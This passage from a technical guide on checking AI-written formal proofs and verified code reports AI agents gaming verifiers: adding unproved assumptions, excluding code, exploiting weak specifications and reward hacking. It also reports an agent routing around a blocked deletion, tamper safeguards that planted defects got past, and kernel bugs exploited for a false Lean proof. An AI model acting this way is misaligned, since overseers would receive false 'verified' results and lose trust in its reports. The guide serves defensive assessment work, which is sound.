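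A proof that fails after a mutation is only partial evidence that the specification excludes the error, because the proof may have depended on some detail of the old code. A different proof could still show that the mutated code meets the specification. To be sure the specification excludes the error, the assessor needs an input for which the mutated program gives an output that the specification forbids.

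Finally, a second party should formalise the informal statement without seeing the first version. A proof that the two versions, A and B, are equivalent does not show that they mean the same thing. If both are true theorems, a tool can prove "A if and only if B" by proving each separately, even if A is about prime numbers and B is about triangles. *SemantEq* (2026) therefore checks that a proof of B from A uses A in every part, and the same for A from B. For two specifications of a program, it is often simpler to look for an output that one allows and the other forbids.

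The second party should preferably be a person, or at least a different AI model. Zhang and colleagues point out that even different models tend to make similar mistakes.

### ProofGate

Most of these tests concern a single result. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, apply automatic checks to all the published proofs of three AI provers. They argue that reported pass rates mix up whether a proof is genuine, whether its statement matches the problem, and whether the problem is vacuous. Their tool makes four checks:

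- It lists the axioms on which each proof depends.
- It searches for banned proof commands.
- It tries to refute the statement with a counterexample.
- It scores how well the formal statement matches the informal one.

The proofs were for miniF2F, a collection of competition problems. The looser trusted base includes Lean's compiler, and the stricter one does not:

| System | Proofs audited | Passed, looser base | Passed, stricter base |
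|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 197 | 197 | 186 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 0 | None to check | None to check |

The 11 Kimina proofs that failed under the stricter base all use a command that relies on compiled code. Goedel's "released proofs" are the problem statements with placeholders where the proofs should be, so nobody outside the project can check whether Goedel proved them.

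Nearly all the proofs were therefore genuine, but the tool rated the statements of 15.2% of the DeepSeek items in miniF2F's test set as misaligned with the original problems. It used SBERT, a language model that measures how similar two texts are. This is a crude way to compare mathematics, because replacing "<" with "≤" hardly changes a text but can make a theorem false. The rate is within 1.2 percentage points of one that experts found in another study, but similar rates don't show that SBERT flagged the right statements. DeepSeek's prover did not cause these mismatches, because miniF2F supplied the statements.

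The abstract gives no rate of vacuous problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers proved between 0 and 13 defects of various kinds in each of seven versions of miniF2F, which have 244 to 488 problems each.

### How often AI systems mistranslate mathematics

Zhang and colleagues asked several AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each translation that compiled, and passing required at least 9 out of 10 from both. The researchers' own agent, GPT-5.2 with search and access to Lean, produced 198 translations that compiled, of which the judges rejected 67. A majority of three human reviewers, who did not know the grades, confirmed that 54 of these were wrong. So at least 27% of the agent's compiled translations did not state the intended theorem.

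Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points on average, but 22.1 of those points came from translations that the judges rejected. An agent that keeps editing a translation until the errors go away may also change its meaning.

More recent models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively. This time GPT-5.2 was the only judge and rejected 54 translations, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found only 4 real errors among them. These results are encouraging, but the review misses about one error in six, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, Opus reviewed some of its own translations, and both models may have been trained on the textbooks.

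The judges were fairly reliable for the older systems. Their verdict matched the human majority on 54 of 59 randomly sampled translations by another system. Pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases, so the human labels are not perfect either. One reviewer gave the faulty matrix statement 10 out of 10, and another gave it 2.

The same AI judge's rejections can become much less reliable as translators improve. Suppose it rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 out of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so only 8% are correct. An assessor should therefore read the judge's reason for a rejection before counting the rejection as evidence of a bad translation.

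Human experts also make mistakes. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing the statements of 50 research theorems in Lean by hand and reviewed each one in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for errors, and checked the findings themselves. Eleven of the 50 formalisations contained mistakes. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems gave an upper bound for a positive quantity, but in the smallest case the bound contained the logarithm of 1, which is 0. Even the published statement may therefore differ from the one the mathematician intended.

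*FaithformBench* (2026) found that one system, Goedel, often silently corrects an invalid statement while translating it. This can mislead a user who wants to know whether the original argument was right. Deliberate cheating seems to be rarer. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested two models that are now old, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 303 logic problems and found no evidence that they systematically distorted the formal version to make a proof possible.

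*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) offers a tool that matches each result in a paper to its Lean version and reports how much of the result that version covers. The tool gave the right status to about 92% of 98 items, and the 2026 paper advises that a person confirm any result the tool reports as fully formalised.

### How often AI-written specifications for code are wrong

Agarwal and colleagues had AI agents write specifications for 581 contest problems in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. Hidden examples of the four kinds decided whether a specification was correct:

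| Model | Specifications that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| Other leading models | 51.1% to 57.8% |
| Open-source models | 21.5% to 25.5% |

The models could often write correct code for problems whose specifications they got wrong. Adding more examples kept lowering the scores, so some real failures may have gone unnoticed. An AI judge did worse than the examples, missing 26% of the failures they caught. The study dates from May 2026 and doesn't include the newest models.

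A program may also pass verification with hardly any specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model was Claude Opus 4.7, and Dafny accepted 1,625 of its 1,640 programs (99.1%), but 94.7% of the accepted programs included no condition on the result. For these, the verifier had proved, for example, that the program finishes, but not that it computes the right answer. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to the separate specification.

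Vempaty and colleagues warn against dismissing the other 98%, because a programmer can write a good condition directly in the code. A condition that does refer to a specification can also be too weak. In their example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its condition refers to a specification called "MaxCorrect", which only requires a result of at least 0. The function returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] and passes. In their own system, every verified program refers to a specification, yet 11.5% of the programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another.

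Ordinary tests can help even after a successful proof. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that passed verification for 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs. The models had the help of test cases, which the verifier also had to prove. These cases consistently caught conditions that were too weak, including some for functions that had already passed verification.

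### Whether it is enough to read the specification

Formal proof is attractive partly because it could replace code review. The user would read only a short specification and leave the code and the proof to the checker. *Lies, damned lies, and proofs* attributes a version of this view to a Lean user known as Gas Station Manager, who holds that an AI system can write software free of hallucinations if it writes directly in Lean and proves the software correct.

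The essay replies that a short, readable specification may be too much to ask, however intelligent the AI system is. It is easy to define a concept in a way that makes the theorem trivial. The specification's writer must also decide how much of the world to include. A proof about a nuclear reactor's controller might have to describe the compiler, the chip and the reactor's temperature. Each addition makes the statement longer, until reviewing it may be as hard as reviewing the code. The statement can leave such details open, so that the proof holds for any compiler or temperature, but many useful properties depend on specific assumptions about them.

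Readers of the essay disagreed about how serious this is. One suggested writing the software in the proof assistant's own language, so that only the compiler could introduce a difference between the program and its model. Someone replied that most people who program with AI will probably stay with Python and TypeScript. Another reader thought Lean could be made much harder to exploit with enough effort. This reader also writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are accidental.

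In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), an online discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute recommends that a trusted party write the formal statement of a famous problem before anyone claims a proof. Timothy Chow adds that this is much harder for an ordinary lemma in a new paper, because the average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the text.

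The evidence suggests that both sides are right about different projects. Sorting has a one-line specification and dozens of possible algorithms, so reading the specification saves a lot of work. It also saves a lot for a theorem with a long proof and few new definitions, as the 99% reduction from Lean Atlas shows. The signature project, at 27.3%, is closer to what the essay describes. Reading the specification may save even less work for business software with hundreds of special rules, since the specification has to include all of them.

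A bug can get past a proof if the code and the specification contain the same mistake. This is unlikely when two people write them separately, but much more likely when one AI system misreads the request and then writes both. The user should therefore at least supply examples of right and wrong results before the system starts.

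## Identify what the AI component produces and what checks it

An AI system may write only a proof, or it may also write the invariants, the specification and the program that checks them all. Some mistakes in this output only waste time, while others produce a false "verified" result. The assessor should list everything the AI system produced and what checks each item.

### What an error costs in each role

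| What the AI system does | What can check it | Cost of an error if that check runs | Cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the proof | A kernel or a verifier | A failed proof | A false "verified" |
| Proposes invariants or lemmas (helper statements) | The verifier, which has to prove each one | A failed proof | A false "verified" |
| Chooses or builds the abstraction | A proof that the abstraction covers everything the program can do | False alarms or "unknown" | A false "verified" |
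| Writes the specification | A person, with examples and tests | Still possibly a false "verified", because the check is incomplete | A false "verified" |
| Writes the checker | A soundness proof that an existing, trusted checker accepts | Rejected proofs that were in fact valid | A false "verified", possibly many times over |
| Judges the result itself | A verifier that makes the real decision | Wasted time | A false "verified" |

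The third row covers two jobs with different risks. If a tool guarantees that any model it builds includes all of the program's behaviors, an AI system can safely choose which details the model keeps, since a bad choice only causes false alarms. Having the AI write new operations for the tool is riskier, because each one needs its own soundness proof.

One agent often does several of these jobs, and a good check on one doesn't help with the others. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote security software together with its specifications and proofs. In one program, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for encryption keys, and the verifier still accepted every proof because no specification included the order of the fields. The mistake surfaced when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with an independent implementation.

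### The generate-and-check principle

An untrusted component cannot make a proof tool unsound if a sound checker that it cannot alter checks everything it outputs. If the user replaces a good AI system with a bad one, or even with random guessing, fewer proofs will succeed, but the checker still won't accept an invalid one.

"Everything" includes more than the proof. An agent that can run commands may also change the verifier's options, the statement to prove or the file that records the verdict. If any of these changes reaches the final result unchecked, the principle no longer applies.

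### A bound for the heating controller

Take the heating controller again, where x is the error in the room's temperature and each minute

x becomes 0.5x + w.

At the start |x| is at most 1, |w| is never more than 1, and the specification says that |x| never exceeds 2.5. Suppose an AI system proposes a bound b, meaning that "|x| is at most b" is supposed to be an invariant that proves the specification. The checker tests three conditions:

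1. **Start.** Every starting value obeys the bound, so 1 ≤ b.
2. **Preservation.** If |x| is at most b now, it is at most b a minute later, so 0.5b + 1 ≤ b.
3. **Limit.** The bound is strong enough for the specification, so b ≤ 2.5.

| Proposed b | Start | Largest error a minute later | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fails, because x can be 1 | 1.25, so not preserved either | Passes | Rejected |
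| 1.8 | Passes | 1.9, so not preserved | Passes | Rejected |
| 2 | Passes | 2, so preserved | Passes | Accepted |
| 3 | Passes | 2.5, so preserved | Fails | Rejected |

The second condition simplifies to b ≥ 2, so the checker accepts only bounds from 2 to 2.5. The bound of 3 is true of the room but too weak to prove the specification, and rejecting it only means making another attempt.

Many verifiers also let a user enter the same statement as an assumption. The verifier then doesn't try to prove it, and ignores every run that breaks it. Suppose the specification says that |x| never exceeds 1.9, and the AI system adds the assumption that |x| is at most 1.8 at the start of each minute. A minute later |x| is at most 0.5 × 1.8 + 1 = 1.9, so the verifier reports "proved". But if w is 1 every minute, the error can go

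1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375,

and it breaks the limit in the fourth minute. The assumption had removed the runs in which the room gets too warm.

With the original limit of 2.5, the tool would also report "proved" under the same assumption, but the specification happens to be true in that case. Testing the controller would never reveal that the proof was worthless, so someone has to look for the assumption.

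### How LEMUR handles proposals

Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2023), in *Lemur*, give formal rules for combining a language model with a verifier, and believe they were the first to do so. Their system, LEMUR, does use the model's proposals as assumptions, but it has to prove them later:

1. The verifier tries to prove the claim. If it reports "proved" or "refuted", the work is done.
2. If it reports "unknown", the language model proposes a helper statement, which LEMUR temporarily assumes.
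3. The verifier checks whether the claim follows from the helper statement. If it can't show this, the model repairs the statement or proposes another.
4. If the claim does follow, LEMUR drops the assumption and makes the helper statement the next thing to prove, if necessary with further proposals.
5. LEMUR normally reports success only when the verifier has proved the latest helper statement with no assumption left.

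In their example, x starts at 0, a loop keeps adding 4, and the claim is that x is never 30. In a verification competition, 19 of the 24 tools failed on a similar problem, although it looks easy. Suppose the model first proposes "x is even", which is true but doesn't help, because 30 is also even. It then strengthens this to "x is a multiple of 4", which rules out 30. The verifier can prove this property because every pass of the loop preserves it.

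The model might instead propose that x always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The claim would follow, because 30 leaves remainder 2. A tool that stopped there would report success based on a false statement. LEMUR also tries to prove the statement, and the verifier refutes it because x starts at 0.

Even a false proposal is sometimes useful. If a statement is either true throughout a run or false throughout it, the verifier can prove the claim twice, once assuming the statement and once assuming its opposite. Every run belongs to one of the two cases, so the claim holds.

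Wu and colleagues prove that LEMUR is sound if the verifier is sound, with no conditions on the language model. The theorem also covers LEMUR's error reports. An assumption only removes program runs, so any error that remains is one the program can produce.

With GPT-4, LEMUR solved 107 of 133 small C programs, compared with 68 for the verifier alone. It also solved 25 of 47 harder competition problems, while two leading verifiers solved one each. One program took 90 proposals.

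### Invariants and proofs since 2025

Later systems mostly divide the work the same way. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to write invariants for C programs with one loop. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) tests how well language models write and repair invariants. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives models a formal specification and has them write both the program and its proof.

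| Work | What the models write | What the checker has to prove | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Loop invariants | Start, preservation and the final claim | 445 of 460 programs, and 47 of 50 with non-linear arithmetic |
| *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* | Loop invariants | That the invariants verify the program | Up to 49% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Programs and proofs | That the program meets the specification | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |

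The tasks differ too much to compare the rows. A low success rate doesn't make the successes less reliable, because the failures are only unsuccessful attempts at a proof.

Li and colleagues show how a model can use a rejection to improve its answer. In one program, a loop counts j from 1 to m and raises or lowers a by 1 each time, and the claim is that a ends up between −m and m. The model's invariants were true, but they left out that j is never more than m + 1, so the claim didn't follow. The system then had the model explain its reasoning, and a language model translated the explanation into small logical steps. A solver found the faulty step, "if j is greater than m, then j equals m + 1", and the model used this feedback to add the missing condition.

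When the feedback said only that the invariants were too weak, the model replaced a good invariant with the claim itself, which the loop doesn't preserve. The translation into logical steps may also be wrong, but that only leads to bad advice, because the verifier Frama-C checks the final invariants from scratch. (The paper also reports an "overall success rate" of 93.1%. That is less than 445 out of 460, presumably because it counts repeated attempts.)

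Bursuc and colleagues take two precautions that an assessor can copy. They insert the model's text into blanks in the original file, so the model can't rewrite the specification. They also search the text for known bypasses, such as Lean's "sorry", and accept a result only if it passes both this search and the verifier. Their weak point was the specifications, many of which AI had translated from one language to another. A language model judged the translations, and a manual check of a random sample found a handful of specifications that trivial programs could satisfy.

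A timeout should count as a failure. *Quokka* (2025) accepts an invariant as correct only if the verifier confirms it within 1.2 times the original solving time. Some correct invariants will miss this deadline, but a slow verifier won't cause a wrong one to be accepted. *LimICE* (2026) has a language model propose lemmas and switches to a conventional learning program when the model fails. Switching may solve more problems, and it is safe as long as the solver checks the suggestions from both.

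The total number of proofs doesn't show what was proved or who wrote the code. Philipp reports that a verifier proved all 49,280 proof obligations (the statements it had to prove) in a collection of security software. For a few parts, such as the AES cipher and some hash functions, these include proofs that the code computes the right result. For most of the rest, including all the network protocols, the proofs show only that the code is free of run-time errors such as reading outside an array. About a tenth of the obligations belong to a module whose code a human wrote.

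AI systems can also repair old proofs. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a seven-year-old program whose proof no longer worked with the latest version of the verifier. An agent fixed it in about an hour, while Ochem had expected the job to take him several days. Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells such tools, but the task suited the method well because the specifications already existed and rerunning the verifier after every change showed what was still unproved.

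### Abstract operations written by AI

An analysis tool needs a sound version of every operation in the program. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to write these versions for neural-network verifiers. Here the operations are activation functions, which a network applies to its intermediate values. A solver-based tool must then prove each candidate sound for every possible input description. If it finds a counterexample, the model tries again.

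The system also tries a sample of inputs to estimate how far an unsound candidate is from being sound, and uses this score only to guide the search. If it runs out of attempts before any candidate passes, it returns the best unsound one with the result "false". Anyone who uses the code without reading the result could therefore install an unsound operation.

For HardSigmoid, a function made of straight lines, the models produced versions that the tool proved sound. But the tool can't handle the curved functions GELU, ELU and Sigmoid, so the researchers checked those by hand. Their description of the GELU version says that the function is monotonic, meaning that it never falls as its input rises, and therefore uses its values at the two ends of an interval as the bounds. In fact GELU falls before it rises:

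| Input | GELU |
|---|---|
| −3 | about −0.004 |
| −0.75 | about −0.17 |
| 0 | 0 |

For inputs from −3 to 0, the ends give an interval from −0.004 to 0, which leaves out −0.17. If the code matches the description, the operation is unsound for the same reason as taking the absolute values of only an interval's two ends.

The experiments would not necessarily expose an unsound operation. Their measure of precision is the share of correctly classified images that the verifier certifies as robust, which was between 94% and 100% for GELU networks. An unsound operation can raise this share by causing the verifier to certify images it should reject.

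*Nice to Meet You* (2025) generates abstract operations by random search, without a language model, and describes most of the candidates as "garbage". The bad candidates do no harm because the solver z3 checks each candidate for all inputs at every number size from 1 to 64 bits, and the system discards any candidate on which z3 times out. The check still depends on the program that translates candidates for z3, and the researchers fixed several bugs in that program.

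### Models that passed without proving the property

Several research groups have seen models get past a verifier without doing the intended work. *AlphaVerus* (2024), which describes a system that writes verified Rust programs, reports that models learned to exploit loopholes in the verification process and produced trivial solutions. The system's developers added a separate critique step to filter these out.

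*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes adding assumptions as a common form of cheating. In its example, a function should report whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model added the statement it was supposed to prove as an assumption, and the verifier accepted the program. The remedy is to compare the program before and after the model's work, looking for new assumptions and altered specifications.

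In the first version of an encryption module, Philipp's agent similarly turned the obligations it couldn't prove into assumptions and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. Later the agent excluded code from verification in many places. An automatic ban on exclusions wasn't practical because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to be excluded. Philipp therefore still relies on the written rule and human review.

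*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned its training reward when the Dafny verifier accepted its programs. One program met a weak specification without solving the task, and another called a helper function that already contained the answer. Searching for assumptions and exclusions would not have caught either problem. The verifier was right to accept both programs, because they met their specifications. The study looked for ways this can happen and gives no overall rate.

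Few rates are available. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports that a system called AutoVerus rejected 12% of its proof candidates as unsafe. The figure suggests that there are many unsafe candidates for filters to catch, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected candidates resulted from a search for loopholes.

### Honest error and reward-driven search

A model might make an ordinary mistake, such as forgetting that a list can be empty, whether or not the checker tests that case. But a reward-driven search tries many candidates and keeps whatever passes, so its errors are concentrated where the check is weak.

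Suppose an AI judge wrongly accepts 1% of faulty proofs. A single faulty proof then has a 1% chance of passing. If an agent submits 100 faulty proofs and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Training against the judge can make this worse. If an AI judge or a set of tests checked a result, an assessor should therefore ask how many attempts came before it, but the number doesn't matter if the check was a sound kernel.

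The finished file often doesn't show why an error is there. An unproved assumption may be a placeholder the agent forgot to remove, or it may be there because it made the verifier report success. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, where AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, Philipp says that honest error can't be distinguished from gaming in the data, and so designs the safeguards to handle both.

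Two incidents in that project show why. One agent wrote a test to compare files, but the file names were wrong, so the test compared none. The agent reported the mistake itself. Another agent had a legitimate task that involved deleting some leftover material. When a safeguard blocked the deletion, the agent tried a different command that the safeguard didn't cover, and a second safeguard stopped it. Looking for suspicious behaviour would probably miss the empty test, and telling an agent to be careful would not reliably prevent the workaround.

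The user gets the same false "verified" in either case, so the safeguard should work whatever the cause. The verifier should have to prove every statement the AI system adds, and a person should approve any it can't prove. Somebody also has to review the specification and try out the tests, because an honest mistake in either one may not involve a bypass.

### Keeping the check out of the AI system's reach

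Philipp tested the project's safeguards by planting known defects. The verified checkers rejected all five false proofs, but the tools meant to stop agents from tampering with the process did much worse:

| Planted defect | Got through at first |
|---|---|
| Change to a protected specification | 2 of 3 |
| Hidden bypass in a proof | 2 of 4 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 of 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 of 3 |

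The agents could not change specifications with their editing tools, for example, but they could with ordinary commands that write to a file. One change to the printing code made a checker display "verified" for a proof it had just rejected.

After repairs, the safeguards stopped every planted defect, but the repairs were made with these defects in mind, so a new variant might still get through. The safeguards also run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent could in principle switch them off. Philipp leaves stronger separation between the two to future work.

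An assessor can get much of that separation by repeating the check somewhere else:

- Start from the saved copy of the statement, and take the definitions and the verifier's settings from files that the AI system could never write to.
- Add only the AI system's code and proofs, and run the verifier under an account to which the AI system has no access.
- List every assumption and every part of the code that the verifier skipped. A person should approve each one, and the approved assumptions belong under A in the full claim.
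- Read the verdict in the verifier's own output and exit status, not in the agent's summary.

Any AI output that has no independent check is part of the trusted base, and the assessor should list it there by name.

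## Re-check a proof written for a proof assistant

An assessor who receives a Lean proof can check it again instead of relying on the AI system's report that Lean accepted it. This takes only the files and a large enough computer, and several programs besides Lean's own kernel can now do it. But an AI-written file can do more than state and prove a theorem, so the assessor needs to know what each kind of check would miss.

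### From source file to kernel

A Lean source file contains statements and instructions for proving them, but usually not the complete proofs. Lean and its tools process the file in several steps:

1. Lean fills in what the author left unsaid. For "2 + 2 = 4", it decides that the numerals stand for natural numbers and looks up the definition of "+" for them.
2. *Tactics*, which are small programs that search for proofs, build a *proof term* that spells out every inference.
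3. The kernel checks that the term proves the statement. If it does, Lean adds the theorem to its *environment*, the store of everything declared so far.
4. Lean saves the new entries in a compiled file, which other files can import.
5. An export program can write the statements and proof terms to a plain data file for other checkers to read.

Lean files can contain *metaprograms*, code that Lean runs while it builds the project, such as tactics and code that changes Lean's notation. A buggy tactic can't do much harm, because the kernel rejects a wrong proof term. But a hostile metaprogram can delete the user's files, add a theorem to the environment without the kernel checking it, or change what a later statement means.

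### What each check catches and misses

Lean's manual lists a series of checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean build | Gaps in the theorem's own proof, and honest bugs in tactics | Gaps and false axioms in imported files |
| Axiom listing | Gaps and added axioms anywhere beneath the theorem | Theorems that skipped the kernel |
| Replay of the compiled files | Theorems that skipped the kernel | Forged compiled files, and statements whose meaning hostile code has changed |
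| Comparison with a trusted statement | Changed statements, and hostile code that runs during the build | Bugs in the kernel, and mistakes in the trusted statement |
| Independent kernels | Bugs that only one kernel has | Bugs that work on every kernel used, flaws in Lean's logic, and mistakes in the trusted statement |

A clean build finishes without errors or warnings. A project's files fix the versions of Lean and its libraries so that other people can compile the same code, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains. Compiling a huge proof can still be hard. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem describes trying to compile the 13 million lines of code. The mathematician put the code in a sandbox, in case it did something harmful, and quickly ran out of memory. The build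 succeeded only after Anthropic lent the mathematician a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean displays its blue check marks even if the proof uses an imported theorem that somebody left unfinished. The command that lists axioms reveals this, because Lean records each gap as an axiom called `sorryAx`. Most mathematics in Lean depends on three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
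- `Classical.choice`: a proof may pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound`: when a proof sorts objects into groups, related objects give the same group.

Any other name on the list needs an explanation. Rute (2025) points out that the command is user-interface code and may have bugs, so a strict check should work out the axioms separately.

A tool called lean4checker (leanchecker in newer releases) replays a proof by reading the theorems from the compiled files and sending them through the kernel again. The assessor should use the `--fresh` option, because otherwise the tool can accept some modules without re-checking them. The tool also does not check that the files have the right structure, which an attacker could exploit.

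A tool called *comparator* does the comparison. Someone writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, the "challenge". Comparator builds the untrusted proof inside a sandbox and exports it. Then, outside the sandbox, it runs the kernel on the export and checks that the proved statement matches the challenge. An earlier edition of Lean's manual suggested this only for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes. The November 2026 edition recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated ones.

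One of comparator's own conditions is that the user has never compiled the proof file on the same machine, because the file could have altered the challenge. In an online discussion (Alexeev and Rute, 2025), Alexeev objects that he often works on a file for a long time before it is finished, and Rute doubts that people meet comparator's conditions in practice. An AI agent may compile its file hundreds of times, so the assessor should run comparator on a machine that the agent has never used. Reservoir, Lean's package directory, also mentions a vulnerability in the sandbox that Linux 7.1 will fix, and gives a command that guards against it until then.

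### Six flawed files

A small experiment shows how the checks differ. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, put one honest file and six flawed ones through four checks. Lean built all seven successfully. Five of the flawed files appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the other that 1 is prime. In the table, nanoda is the independent checker written in Rust, which Sonny set to allow only the three standard axioms:

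| Flaw | Build | Axiom listing | Replay | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false statement is an added axiom | Passes | Shows it | Passes | Refuses |
| The proof is a "sorry" | Passes with a warning | Shows it | Passes | Refuses |
| An option switches the kernel's check off | Passes | Shows nothing | Rejects | Fails |
| The number system has only one number, so all sums are equal | Passes | Nothing unusual | Passes | Passes |
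| "+" adds one too many | Passes | Shows nothing | Passes | Passes |
| The definition of "prime" forgets to exclude 1 | Passes | Nothing unusual | Passes | Passes |

Sonny is not a well-known authority, but the files are only a few lines long and anyone with Lean can repeat the experiment. The experiment also shows that the stricter checks don't replace the simpler ones. Replay accepts the added axiom, even though it is false, because the theorem does follow from it, so the assessor still has to read the list of axioms.

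The bottom three files contain valid proofs of statements that most readers would misunderstand. Comparator would reject the strange "+" if the challenge used the ordinary one. It would not detect the wrong definition of "prime" if the challenge contained the same definition, so somebody still has to read and test the statement.

### Why compiled evaluation needs more trust

Some proofs need a long calculation. To prove that 2,147,483,647 is prime, for example, Lean could try every possible divisor up to 46,340. Lean's kernel has fast built-in arithmetic for each division, but it has to do the rest of the calculation by unfolding definitions one step at a time, which is slow. Lean can instead compile the calculation to machine code, run it, and add the answer as an axiom.

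The theorem then depends on the compiler. It also depends on any faster replacement the compiler uses for a library function, because the replacement must give the same answer as the function's logical definition for every input. If they differ for one input, someone can prove a false statement. Trail of Bits got its short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem this way in September 2026.

In releases up to 4.28.0, such a theorem lists an axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`. Lean's developers consider some uses of the compiler generally trustworthy, such as a tactic for bit-level arithmetic that always runs the same vetted code. An AI system that may compile any calculation has far more opportunities to find a mismatch. Independent checkers can't repeat the calculation to verify it, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. For a high-stakes result, it is better to have the kernel do the calculation,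 even if that takes many hours.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about repeatedly applying a rule to a positive whole number. The rule halves the number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

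On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of a conjecture. It contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true. Since anything follows from "False", the same trick would also have proved the conjecture.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes much of the Lean developers' postmortem on a missing check in the kernel. Lean users can define one data type in terms of another, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates a helper type for such definitions, and in the process it could drop a part of the definition that nothing else used before checking it. Lean's front end does check that part, so ordinary code could not cause the problem, but a metaprogram could bypass the front end and send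 a definition directly to the kernel. The developers call this an implementation bug, meaning that Lean's logic was sound but the kernel didn't implement it correctly.

The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which does check the part that Lean's kernel missed. That version had an unrelated bug: it didn't verify a type's name in another kind of expression. The proof was designed so that the old nanoda would accept the expression that Lean's kernel never checked. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested instead that AI models had become good enough to find such bugs.

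The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug also worked against comparator. Comparator was safe from Patrick Hulin's kernel bug, which Lean's developers had fixed six days earlier, because it runs hostile code and the kernel in separate processes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that Hulin's bug required both to run in the same process.

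The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. In August, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026) described another precaution, in which the kernel rejects more kinds of definitions that could hide something from its checks.

### Two checkers against chance and against a search

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both accept only one in

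1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000.

If half of the faulty proofs that get past one checker also get past the other, the figure is only one in 2,000. That can happen when two programs share code or ideas. For example, in July the checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for data types is a port of the kernel's.

Independence helps much less against someone who is looking for a way through. Suppose it takes 1,000 attempts, on average, to find a trick that works on one checker. An attacker can look for a trick against each checker separately and then put both into one proof, which takes about

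1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000

attempts, plus the work of combining them. The chances multiply for random errors, but the costs of a search only add up. A third checker would reduce random errors to one in a billion but raise the cost of the search to only about 3,000 attempts.

This calculation assumes that every checker has a bug to find and that the tricks can be combined, as they were in the Collatz case. Two tricks may conflict if one checker examines the expression that contains the other trick. If one checker has no such bug, the attacker fails however long the search takes.

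Training an AI to get its proofs accepted can lead it to exploit bugs in a checker, as an attacker would, even if nobody intends to cheat. So an assessor should keep every checker up to date. In July, a current version of nanoda would have rejected the false proof, but the version from a week earlier accepted it.

### Independent checkers and what people have proved about them

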